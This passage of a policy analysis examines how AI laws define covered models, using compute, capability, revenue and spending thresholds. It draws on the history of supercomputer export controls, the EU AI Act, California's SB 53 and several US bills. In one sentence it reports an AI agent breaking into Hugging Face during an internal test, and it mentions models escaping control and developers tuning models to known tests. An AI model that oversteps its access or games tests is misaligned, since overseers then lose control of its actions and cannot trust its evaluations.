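The rows describe slightly different rules, but the limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about twofold a year. The government had to raise it because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 limit. Intel's new Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last increase. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, and the government set the limit at exactly that figure.

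The law required the President to report to Congress on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising one of the limits. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found in *Export Controls* that the executive branch had raised the limits because it thought computers at the old levels were too widely available to control, and that it had not explained which security interests the limits protected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the President's report on the 190,000 limit for concentrating on availability, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found the next report incomplete too. GAO published both criticisms after the new limits had taken effect.

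The result was close to a frontier-relative rule that officials updated by hand, and it had the same weakness. According to an often repeated story, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer that ran at 958 MTOPS. By 2002 an American company could sell China a machine about 200 times as fast without a license. Once other countries sold slower machines, controlling them may have become pointless, but they were still just as useful for designing aircraft.

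Raising the limit also did not fix the flaws in MTOPS itself. Buyers could link several computers that were each below the limit, and a House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the formula barely distinguished clusters of cheap processors from custom-built machines with far more military value. The formula could also overstate the clusters' scientific computing power by a factor of two.

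A study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, but the bureau didn't replace it until April 2006. The replacement process took about two years. The government assessed its needs in 2004, won the agreement of some 40 countries in December 2005, reported to Congress in February 2006 and published the rule two months later. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years before the change.

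Officials also left one threshold unchanged when they raised others, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2006 that it had been "repeatedly overlooked." It exempted computers up to 500 MTOPS from an extra licensing procedure. This helped exporters while national-security controls began at 260 MTOPS, but from 1998 those controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption had no effect. The European Commission's fallback test for modified AI models avoids this problem because its threshold is set at a third of the main one and changes with it.

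### The European Commission's power

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does so by delegated act, which changes a non-essential part of a law without new legislation. Article 51(3) lists reasons for a change, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. These two developments can justify opposite changes, so the Commission could raise or lower the threshold.

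Article 97 of the Act then gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow by half in three months and more than double in six. The procedure is fast enough to update the threshold every year, provided the Commission starts it.

The Commission has had expert advice to raise the threshold since 2025, when Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for its research service. They think the current threshold of 10²⁵ covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged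 from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could hardly have planned its staffing around the current threshold.

MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on its plans for the threshold. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and member states had urged one. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by late 2026, so it began enforcing the rules in August with a figure from 2023.

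The delay matters less than it would under a law with only a compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model poses none despite exceeding the threshold. But both routes take work for every model, and the phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline for the Commission to decide anything.

### California and the National Security Agency

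Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. But only the legislature can change the 10²⁶ threshold, by passing an amendment. This makes elected representatives accountable for every change and gives developers months of notice, but the threshold could stay the same for years if legislators ignored the recommendations.

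The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

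The NSA's director can change this threshold in a day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government may widen or narrow the scope of its reviews without public notice or consultation. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves that to the classified process. The advantage of secrecy is that developers can't tune a model to tests they have never seen.

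Since the framework is voluntary and the order rules out using it as a licensing requirement, a change in the threshold imposes no legal duty by itself. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend in a compulsory law. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that US regulations must be concrete enough to tell people whether they are covered. If the threshold were classified, a small team about to publish its model's weights would have to ask the government to find out.

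### How a US agency changes a rule

If Congress gave the job to an ordinary agency, the agency would normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the main steps:

1. The agency publishes the proposed change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. It gives the public time to comment.
3. It responds to the comments and publishes a final rule.
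4. It waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

A rule with large economic effects also goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that compares costs and benefits. Its review typically adds several months.

Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that the whole process takes from six months to over four years. The Food and Drug Administration averages 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation 1.5 years, according to their internal estimates. A minor change to a definition might take less time.

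These delays are long compared with the growth of AI training. Suppose an agency proposes a threshold at one tenth of the largest training run, and runs grow fivefold a year. If the threshold takes effect after 1.5 years, it will be less than one hundredth of the largest run, and after 3.5 years, about 1/2,800. The agency could set the threshold higher to allow for growth, as Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU, where a threshold reviewed every six months would allow for a doubling of compute. That works over six months, but over 3.5 years the threshold needed differs by a factor of more than two depending on whether runs grow fourfold or fivefold a year.

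Executive Order 14110 is a recent example of slow updating. It required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and it set 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder until the department did so. The placeholder still applied when President Trump revoked the order, fifteen months after it was signed.

Agencies can change rules faster if they have "good cause" to skip the usual steps. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect for a rule against selling advanced AI chips to China. Another agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on the sale of farm produce, because it couldn't predict weather and markets a month ahead. An AI regulator could similarly argue that it can't predict the next large training run, but a court might disagree. Congress can settle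 the question by shortening the comment period, setting a deadline, or letting a rule take effect before the public comments on it.

### What Congress has to spell out

An agency also needs legal authority to choose the threshold. Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so courts now accept an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

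*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department decided the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because the court found its reading reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading fitted the law better, and the department would be more likely to lose.

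"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor", and its meaning changes faster. If a law covered frontier models without defining the term, a developer could challenge any threshold the agency chose. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term, and a statute that did so would be much safer. Its wording would still matter, because an agency with explicit power to set a compute figure might have no power to switch to capability tests if compute stopped being useful as a measure. It would then have the same problem as the officials who were stuck with MTOPS.

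Congress could instead grant a very broad power, but two other doctrines make that risky. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could be such a matter in some settings. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency some principle to follow. That requirement has been easy to satisfy, and the Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

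### A law that names the frontier

Congress would avoid many of these problems by writing the formula into the statute. Suppose a law covered every model trained with at least one tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Congress would have made the policy decision, and the agency would only have to find out how large that run was. Such a law should survive even Gorsuch's stricter test. The threshold would rise each time a training run set a new record, without public comment or White House review.

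A law that covered "the most advanced models" without giving a formula would be far weaker. Its threshold would nominally move with the frontier, but any number the agency used would be its own interpretation of a vague phrase. A developer could argue that the phrase covered only the top three models, the agency could argue that it covered the top twenty, and a judge would have to decide. Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest generic drug review as a template for comparing models. The Food and Drug Administration reviews a generic drug less strictly if its maker shows that it is sufficiently similar to an approved drug. Congress could likewise let developers show that a new model is similar enough to one that regulators have already examined.

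Agencies have less freedom than Congress to write formulas. A federal regulation may adopt an outside standard, but only a particular version, which it must name. If an agency set its threshold at one tenth of the largest run in Epoch AI's database, it would probably have to name an edition of the database and issue a new rule to adopt each later one. Congress can adopt future versions as well. It defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, an outside list of medicines, including future editions. It also required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt future revisions of an industry standard for toys.

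The bar applies to outside standards, so an agency might still be allowed to use a formula based on compute figures that developers report to it. The AI Diffusion Rule had a partly moving threshold, but it is defunct and is little guide to what a court would allow.

Even if the statute set the threshold by formula, Congress would have to name an agency to collect the compute figures and publish the resulting number. Otherwise, the courts would have to settle disputes over it.

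### The fear of a lower threshold

Open-source developers have particular reason to distrust a threshold that an agency can lower at will, because they can't add safeguards to weights they have already published and may have no revenue to pay for audits. Distrust of the proposed agency was a large part of the objection to licensing in the 2023 LessWrong debate. Big technology companies that gained influence over such an agency would benefit from rules that burdened free competitors.

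*Legal Considerations* raises a similar concern about a very broad definition, which would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate. Developers may worry about this even if they don't think officials are malicious, because an agency that gets blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for useful models has a reason to lower the threshold as a precaution.

One argument for letting officials lower a threshold is that a danger may appear below it. Suppose researchers find a training method that lets a model trained with 10²³ FLOP guide a novice through making a virus. If the statute fixes the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or lets officials only raise it, the government has to wait for new legislation to cover such models. Meanwhile, anyone who uses the method can publish the weights. A formula tied to the largest training run would not help either, because it can only raise the threshold.

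The supercomputer controls suggest that pressure from industry tends to raise thresholds. Every change in the table was an increase. The House committee that investigated sales to China recommended lowering the limits for China if it refused inspections, but the administration raised those limits two months after the committee published its findings. This is only mildly reassuring for open-source developers, because the computer makers who wanted higher limits were large exporters with much more influence than a small team with no sales.

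Both sides could accept giving officials a narrower power than control of the general threshold, such as the EU's power to designate individual models. Designation can cover a small model with a dangerous ability without covering every other model of its size. Officials would need evidence about that model, which would make it harder to cover a whole class of developers by accident or on purpose. But designation comes too late if the agency first hears of an open model after its release. If many developers could cheaply reproduce a dangerous ability, only a rule that applied to every model of that kind before release would help.

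### Dates, reasons and limits on each change

Legislators who give an agency this power can limit its use. The simplest safeguard is to fix review dates. Erben and colleagues recommend twice-yearly reviews of how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. The agency could also hold an extra review after an important development. A statute could include a formula that sets the threshold whenever the agency misses a review date, so that an outdated number doesn't stay in force.

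Requiring reasons did little good in the supercomputer case, because the limits rose even when the reasons were incomplete. The requirement would do more if someone could stop a badly justified change before it took effect, as the European Parliament and the Council can. Before lowering an AI threshold, the agency could be required to name the dangerous ability, give evidence that models of that size have it, and explain why designating individual models would not be enough. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only after other tools had failed.

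Waiting periods for threshold changes have to be short enough to keep up with the technology. Under a 1997 law, a higher notification limit for computer exports took effect only six months after the President justified it to Congress. The increases announced in the summer of 1999 took effect on February 1, 2000, and the administration announced the next ones the same day. By 2006 the wait had fallen to 60 days.

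A cap on the size of each change would protect developers from sudden shocks, but a tight cap would make the threshold too slow to adjust. If an agency could at most halve the threshold each year, it would need seven years to get from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. If it could cut the threshold tenfold each year, it would need two. At the present rate of growth, a cap on increases would have to allow at least a fivefold rise each year for the threshold to keep up with the frontier. Legislators could reasonably make the threshold easier to raise than to lower, and set a minimum below which only they could lower it.

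For emergencies, legislators could allow a larger reduction in the threshold that lapses after six months unless the agency confirms it through the ordinary procedure. The reduction should apply to all unpublished models, even those already in training. Erben and colleagues note that training runs typically take two to six months, so exempting every run in progress could exempt the models that prompted the reduction. Developers covered by the emergency rule could finish training and would only have to test for the named danger before release. Testing would still delay an open release, but it would cost much less than full compliance with rules meant for the largest companies.

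## Rules that combine several tests or cover companies by size

No single measurement reliably identifies dangerous models, and officials can take years to correct a threshold that has stopped working. Lawmakers can rely less on any one number by combining several tests. They can also base a rule on the size of the company that builds a model instead of measuring the model itself.

### "Either" and "both"

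An "either" rule covers every model that meets at least one of two tests, so a dangerous model is exempt only if it meets neither. A "both" rule protects small developers by exempting any model that falls short on even one test.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones. Two tests each cover 80% of the dangerous models and mistakenly cover 10% of the harmless ones, and the two tests' mistakes are unrelated.

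| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 100 |
| Either test | 96 | 190 |
| Both tests | 64 | 10 |

Replacing a single test with a rule that covers models meeting either of two tests adds 16 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if missing one dangerous model does society more harm than regulating about six harmless ones. A short report burdens the developer of a harmless model much less than a license does, so the broader rule is easier to justify when the duties are light.

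Combining tests helps little if they misclassify the same models. Training compute and training cost rise together, and a small firm's distilled model can fall below both thresholds. A test of dangerous abilities overlaps much less with a test of the company's budget, so a rule that applies when either of those two is met misses fewer models.

The coverage of the two kinds of rule also changes differently over time. An "either" rule covers every model that meets its loosest test, which is how a count of training tokens came to largely determine which models the 2023 licensing plan covered. SB 1047 had a "both" rule, which can cover no more models than its strictest test does, and its cost floor would have become the strictest test as chips got cheaper.

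The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that meet both a training-cost test and a revenue test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from them, and a new product has no revenue from the previous year, so either could fall outside the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would not have applied to that incident, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

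### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws apply to large AI developers, whatever models they train. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

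They argue in part that training compute is getting harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count a run that failed and restarted, or the computing that a model does if it keeps learning after release. Suppose a covered model produces a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is also covered. If states answer these questions differently, one model could be covered in California and exempt in New York.

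They also point to dangers that no test of a single model can detect. A company might fail to guard an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build powerful models. Or it might own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that lacks information about making viruses and a weaker model that has it. A law that covers the company can address its security, its staff and how its models work together.

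American law regulates banks and insurers as whole companies because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky. Drug regulators examine each product, since a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. A hosted AI model is closer to a bank's product, while an open-weight model is closer to a drug in one respect, because the developer's later conduct can't change the copies people already have.

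Covering companies also removes the need to define a "new model", because a covered developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a fair criticism of a fixed capability threshold that relies on voluntary testing, but a weaker one where the law requires the tests.

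A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in so small an industry. They also expect company thresholds to need fewer updates than model thresholds. But a fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated. If a developer's research budget grew 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs has, a company spending $85 million now would pass $1 billion in two years. Falling chip prices, however, would not bring a student project under such a rule.

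The more serious weakness is that a rule based on company spending would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little. Ball raised a similar objection in 2024 to compute thresholds that rise with the frontier. In their 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that covering only certain companies would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, and recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

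Representative Pramila Jayapal would drop the model test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new agency. The framework doesn't define "AI company", and without a model test, that definition would determine whether a five-person firm that fine-tunes open models needs a federal charter.

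### The $500 million revenue test

The state laws combine a model test with a company test. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer with basic duties. If the developer and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. Utah legislators considered a bill with the same two thresholds in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it.

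Revenue is a convenient measure because companies already calculate it and rarely want it to be low. However, it is a poor indicator of what a company's models can do. A laboratory that spends $3 billion of investors' money on research and sells nothing would have only the basic duties, while a retailer with $600 million in sales would have the heavier ones if it trained a single model above the compute threshold.

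Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research budget test could cover a laboratory with no sales. The revenue test counts only AI revenue, so a retailer with large sales of other goods would not be covered on the basis of those sales.

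In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classes models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and that the investor David Sacks thinks it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is a low threshold, since such a training run may cost well under $1 million by 2030. But if the draft keeps the framework's company test, a startup would be exempt until it had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. The compute test would soon exclude almost nobody, so whether a developer was covered would depend almost entirely on the company test.

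It is reasonable to look for commercial motives in a bill written by a company it would regulate. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many safety concerns are sincere, but notes that cheap open models threaten the companies raising them. The framework's coverage test exempts small rivals, which gives little support to the idea that Anthropic wants to burden them, but the test could still cover large Chinese developers.

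Safety advocates object mainly to how hard the draft makes it to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. For an open model, the court would have to act before the upload, when imminent danger is hardest to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

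Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a November 30 outline that includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model. Developers would need to know before training whether the requirement covers them, so the coverage test could use last year's revenue, this year's research budget or planned compute.

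### A small firm and a large foreign one

Suppose a firm with 20 employees and almost no revenue distills a strong model and publishes the weights. If training takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the computing costs about $5 million at 2026 prices, or 0.5% of a $1 billion spending threshold. The state laws don't cover the firm because its model is below 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Anthropic's framework with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the model is large enough but the company is too small. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule also exempts the firm.

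A law could instead make the teacher's developer responsible for preventing distillation. That might work if the teacher is a closed model and its developer can detect a customer collecting huge numbers of outputs. It fails if the teacher's weights are public, because the small firm can generate the outputs on rented machines. Lawmakers who want to cover the firm therefore need an "either" rule, under which a dangerous ability is enough by itself to trigger the rule.

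Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that DeepSeek was raising $7.4 billion, and that outside testers had put the abilities and cyber risk of DeepSeek V4 Pro three to six months behind the Western frontier. With that much money, DeepSeek could easily spend $1 billion a year on research, and a rule based only on spending would then cover it. The state laws would not, however rich the company became, because Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro's training compute was less than a tenth of their threshold. If that estimate is right, the model would also fall 3% short of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so even with that lower threshold, a rule that requires both a large model and a large company would not cover DeepSeek.

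Regulators would also have trouble verifying a foreign developer's size and compute use. A private company in China doesn't have to show its accounts to an American agency, and only the company knows exactly how much compute it used. But anyone can download its published weights, so an agency can test them for dangerous abilities without the developer's cooperation. For foreign open models, a capability test is therefore easier to apply than a test of compute or company size, although the agency may not have access to the model before its public release.

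### The FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines tests of compute, revenue and spending. As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts those developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

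| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside body assess whether safeguards are adequate |

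The sponsors' June draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, ArcaMax reported. The July version relies mainly on spending. Unlike California's law, it treats a laboratory that takes in $60 million over three years and spends $1 billion as large, and excludes a company with $600 million in yearly sales that has spent only $200 million on AI. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, an independent laboratory that spends $2 billion and gives its models away stays in the lowest tier.

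These thresholds are fixed, but an under secretary of commerce may raise them by regulation, though not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. But if a model trained with 10²⁴ operations turned out to be dangerous, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. The under secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which is long enough for the largest training runs to double at their present rate of growth.

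The bill has no exemption for open weights. Publishing them counts as deploying the model, so the developer must issue a report on its abilities and risks. A company that first sells access to a model and later releases the weights needs a new report if the release calls for a new risk assessment. The duty to keep weights secure applies only to weights that are not public. For now, the bill would cover no open model with a public compute estimate, because none has passed 10²⁶ operations.

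One definition in the bill is relevant to the problem of a baseline that rises with each release. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it outside AI models. A developer could not rely on that exclusion just because a rival's open model already gave the same instructions for a weapon.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power is much stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft, because the secretary acts first and the developer then has to challenge the order.

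On November 19, Trahan summarized a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, the text had not been released by November 26, so the July figures may change. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two newer proposals would impose heavier duties, which makes their coverage tests more important. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which a developer of an advanced model needs approval before release. The developer of an open model would need approval before uploading it.

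The SAFE AI Act is now a discussion draft. Its sponsors were still asking for advice on the text when they announced an outline of it on November 19. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises rules that are "built to adapt as the technology changes". The announcement refers to frontier models but contains no numerical threshold and doesn't name an official who would adjust one.

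The SAFE AI Act seems to need some test of company size, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and no government has enough experts to send one to every startup. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also make a company keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. These limits would compare a company's models with its own earlier ones, so they wouldn't depend on a rival's training run.

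Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covered modified copies on other people's machines, many companies would stop publishing weights, wherever the threshold was set. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, a threshold set at the frontier when Congress voted would by then be about a tenth of the frontier level.

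### Five models under six rules

The differences are easiest to see with invented models. Suppose the largest training run so far took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the dangerous capability is completing a long simulated attack on a computer network. Suppose also that the open model is about five months behind the leader, close to the gap of just over four months that Tom's Hardware cites from a September report by Mozilla.

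| Model | Developer's training compute (FLOP) | Points behind the best | Completes the attack? | Developer's yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 2 × 10²⁷ | 0 | Yes | $10 billion |
| Open model, months behind | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Yes | $1.5 billion |
| Small distilled open model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10 | Yes | $10 million |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune of the open model | 10²⁰ | 6 | Yes | $500 |
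| Frontier model of 20 months ago | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 23 | No | $10 billion |

The six rules are:

- **Fixed compute:** more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Fixed danger:** the model completes the attack within a set budget.
- **Relative compute:** at least a tenth of the largest run, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at present.
- **Relative performance:** within seven points of the best model.
- **Company size:** more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.
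- **Filter, then tests:** every model above 10²⁵ FLOP takes the attack test, and those that complete the attack get full duties.

The compute rules count only what the developer itself used, and regulators compare models with the frontier continuously.

| Model | Fixed compute | Fixed danger | Relative compute | Relative performance | Company size | Filter, then tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
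| Closed frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full duties |
| Open, months behind | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Full duties |
| Small distilled open | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Old frontier | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Tests only |

The fixed compute rule covers the old frontier model, which can't complete the attack, but exempts the newer open model, which can. Because of better training methods, the open model scores 17 points higher than the old one with about a third as much compute.

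The open model scores only one point above the cutoff for the relative-performance rule. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, the rule will exempt the model within a month, even though the model will still be able to complete the attack.

Only the fixed danger rule covers the small distilled model. Distillation reduced the model's general ability enough to put it outside the seven-point distance, but the model kept the skill that the attack test measures. The filter misses it because its training used half the compute that triggers a test. The "Yes" under fixed danger also depends on someone running the attack test. If the law leaves testing to firms, a firm that doesn't test its model won't know that the law applies.

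The hobbyist's two "Yes" cells would achieve little, because the fine-tune can do what its parent could already do and an agency would struggle to find its maker. The hobbyist's "No" under the filter depends on how the statute counts compute. California's law adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning. Since the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that method would put every fine-tuned copy above a filter of 10²⁵. A New York State Senate bill with the same wording avoids treating hobbyists as frontier developers by limiting the term to a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition is less explicit, so Congress could improve it by copying the states' phrase.

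The company rule still covers the old frontier model because it covers everything the model's developer does. This need not be wasteful, since the company could cover the model in one line of its regular report. Under the filter, the developer has to run one round of tests on the old model. Both relative rules exempt the model, which is the right result if it fails the attack test, but they would also exempt it if it passed.

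A rule that covered models meeting either the company-size test or the attack test would include all five. A rule that required both would cover only the closed frontier model and the open model a few months behind it. The "either" version would be less burdensome if each test led to different duties. Companies that spend more than $1 billion could have to report regularly on all their work, while a small developer whose model completes the attack would only have to address that danger before publishing the weights. Lawmakers could exempt fine-tunes that add no dangerous ability to a model already in circulation, which would spare most hobbyists.
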